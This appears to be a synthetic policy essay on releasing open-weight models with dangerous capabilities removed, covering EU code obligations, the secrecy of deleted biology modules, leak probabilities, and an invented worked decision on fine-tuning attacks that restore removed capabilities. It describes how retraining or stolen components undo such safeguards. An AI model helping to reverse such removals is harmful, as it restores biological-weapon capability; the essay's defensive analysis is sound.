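Thinking Machines Lab is more cautious about removal. It is interested in whether filtering or later training can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". Concordia AI and Z.AI note that researchers have demonstrated removable modules only at small scale. They consider data filtering one of the most durable defences available, but don't think developers should rely on it alone.

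In July 2026, after critics accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models, Anthropic said that it opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also said that modular training, which it developed with AE Studio, may make open weights safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells access to hosted models and helped to develop GRAM. But mandatory testing would also apply to its own models, and a variant whose restrictions survived retraining could pass.

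In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Publishing the weights of a model that poses systemic risk does not exempt it from the Act. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer's duties include evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under the code, safeguards should be robust enough for the way the developer plans to release the model, which may include withstanding fine-tuning attacks. The code's examples of safeguards include holding back the weights at first.

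*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that, for open-weight models, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users, because developers can hardly monitor these models afterwards. A business that modifies a published model can also take on some duties, becoming a provider in its own right if its changes significantly alter the model's capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, this could happen to a company that accidentally restored a removed capability through fine-tuning.

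A developer could also publish a restricted variant under a licence that forbids users from restoring the removed capabilities. This might deter honest businesses, but Özcan and colleagues point out that licence terms are hard to enforce. They cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

### The case for openness and the cost of withholding

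Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Deeb and Roger could show that unlearning left facts in a model because they could retrain Meta's Llama, and Proud and Fram needed the weights of Qwen and Gemma to find what their edits had missed. If every developer offered only hosted access, much of the research on whether removal works would depend on the companies that make the models.

Concordia AI and Z.AI describe several other benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect, and security teams can use one during an attack without relying on an outside provider. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry open letter published by Microsoft, compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet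 because developers around the world could study and improve it.

Users who depend on a hosted model can lose access through no fault of their own. Customers lost access to Anthropic's two models because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Anthropic argued that the capability that prompted the order was already widely available, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web concluded that restricting one capable model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules.

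That argument is strong when an equivalent model is available, but it doesn't apply to the first model that crosses a threshold. It also depends on what other developers do, since, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer may therefore give up the benefits of openness and delay the danger by only a few months.

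Supporters of openness often argue that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but Anthropic doubts that this is always true. Its main worry is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. The argument for openness is stronger in cybersecurity because defenders can use the same model to repair their software. This suggests that developers should be stricter about releasing biology capabilities than cybersecurity ones.

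A restricted variant would preserve most of these benefits for most users. The hospital could still keep its records private, and outside researchers could still inspect the weights. People who work in or near the removed subject would lose the most, because REX lowered scores on ordinary biology and health by about 20 points. They could apply for access to the full model, but vetting tends to favour well-known institutions. A small public health laboratory in a poor country may need virology capabilities as much as a famous university does but have much less chance of approval.

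### Keeping the deleted component secret

Removing a component creates a security problem that filtering alone does not, because the removed component still exists and can be added back to the file that everyone has downloaded. Putting REX's experts back raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so someone who stole them could restore that capability without biology papers or further training.

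The missing component is also small. REX adds eight experts to the 256 in each layer, or roughly one billion parameters in a model of 35 billion. In the usual 16-bit format, the added experts would take up about two gigabytes, compared with about 70 for the whole model. They are therefore easier to copy unnoticed than the whole model, and a limit on how much data can leave a server protects them less.

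A developer that filters its data and trains only the restricted variant has no hazardous component for a thief to steal. If it also trains a full model separately, a thief would have to steal that entire model. Structural removal saves the developer a second training run, but releasing the restricted variant then publishes about 97% of the full model, so a thief would need to steal only the rest.

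The risk grows with every copy. Jin and colleagues intend authorised users to receive the full model, and some of those users will have weaker security than the developer. Suppose each organisation that holds the deleted component has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

and with 200 organisations it is

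1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The developer can avoid most of this by keeping the component on its own servers and letting vetted users send questions to a hosted full model. Those users would lose the privacy and independence of running the model themselves, so some laboratories with confidential data may refuse. For biology, the extra security seems to outweigh these drawbacks.

A leak would also be permanent, because the developer can't change the copies of the public model that people already have, and the stolen component would work with all of them. If the developer has no vetted users who need the capability, it should destroy the component.

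DeepSeek's policy includes protection against theft of model parameters. The EU code also requires security measures until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. A developer that publishes only a restricted variant would therefore still have to protect the full model. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is sensible for ordinary models, but a comparison of general capability could miss a component that adds one dangerous skill to a model of moderate ability.

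### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has a test of practical biology tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and has decided in advance not to publish any model that could reach 50. Its full model scores 62, and a restricted variant with a biology module deleted scores 31. The best model already available for download scores 45. All these figures are invented, as are the results of the retraining tests below. Those tests assume that computing costs two dollars per processor-hour.

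| Spent on retraining the variant | Processor-hours | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31 |
| $100 | 50 | 36 |
| $10,000 | 5,000 | 44 |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 57 |

If the developer stopped testing at $100, the variant would look safe, even though $100 is more than any of the large attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost. At $10,000 the score is still below 50, but it has risen by eight points for a hundredfold increase in spending. Another rise of the same size would take it to 52, so the developer should keep testing. The $1 million attack confirms that the score can pass 50, so by its own rule the developer should not publish the variant.

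Even if hardly anyone would spend $1 million on this, a single team that did could post the result online for everyone else.

A better objection is that the same team could retrain a model that is already public. To test this, the developer has to run the same $1 million retraining attack on both models. The existing model's current score of 45 isn't enough for a comparison, because the variant looks much weaker than that before retraining and considerably stronger afterwards. If the existing model reaches only 48 after the attack, the variant would be the first downloadable model that anyone could retrain past the threshold, and the case against publishing would be strong.

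If the existing model reaches 60, publishing the variant would add little to what a well-funded attacker can already do. The developer could reasonably publish if it had allowed for this exception in advance and the variant is no easier to run or retrain than the existing model. It should then say that the removal did not meet the original standard and that it is publishing because of the existing model. A developer with a strict ceiling that applies regardless of what other models can do would still refuse to publish.

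Under DeepSeek's tiers, the variant's biology score of 31 before retraining would put it in L1, because it is below 45. Its score of 57 after retraining would put it in at least L2, if DeepSeek still used the existing model's published score for comparison. The same file could therefore receive either a routine assessment or a full red-line analysis, depending on whether the developer measured it before or after retraining.

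Now suppose the developer has tested only up to $10,000, and the $1 million test would take three more months. It thinks there is a 10% chance that this test would show the variant to be dangerous. The model will be useful for two years. Let B be the monthly benefit of having the weights public, and h the monthly harm if the variant turns out to be dangerous. The expected values are

publish now: 24B − 0.1 × 24h = 24B − 2.4h

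test first, then publish only if the variant passes: 0.9 × 21B = 18.9B

Testing first is better if h is more than about 2.1 times B.

The result would be different if the developer could take the weights back. It could publish immediately, run the test at the same time, and withdraw the model after three months if it failed:

publish now, with recall: 0.9 × 24B + 0.1 × (3B − 3h) = 21.9B − 0.3h

Testing first would then be better only if h were more than 10 times B. Because the developer can't recall published weights, a much smaller possible harm justifies the delay.

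The calculation probably understates the case for waiting. It assumes that the harm stops after two years, although people could keep using the weights after that. It also spreads the harm evenly over time, but a single biological attack could outweigh all the benefits at once. And it counts the three months of testing as a complete loss to the public, even though the developer could offer hosted access in the meantime.

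The developer should therefore host the model while it runs the larger test, with the biology module switched off for the public and on for vetted users. If the score after the $1 million attack is 57 and no comparable model is already public, it should keep the weights private and try a better removal method. It could reconsider if society becomes better protected, for example because more DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

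If the score is 41, the developer has a good case for publishing the restricted variant. The developer would then have to keep the module secret for as long as anyone might still use the published variant, because a leak would let anyone restore their copy's score to about 62.
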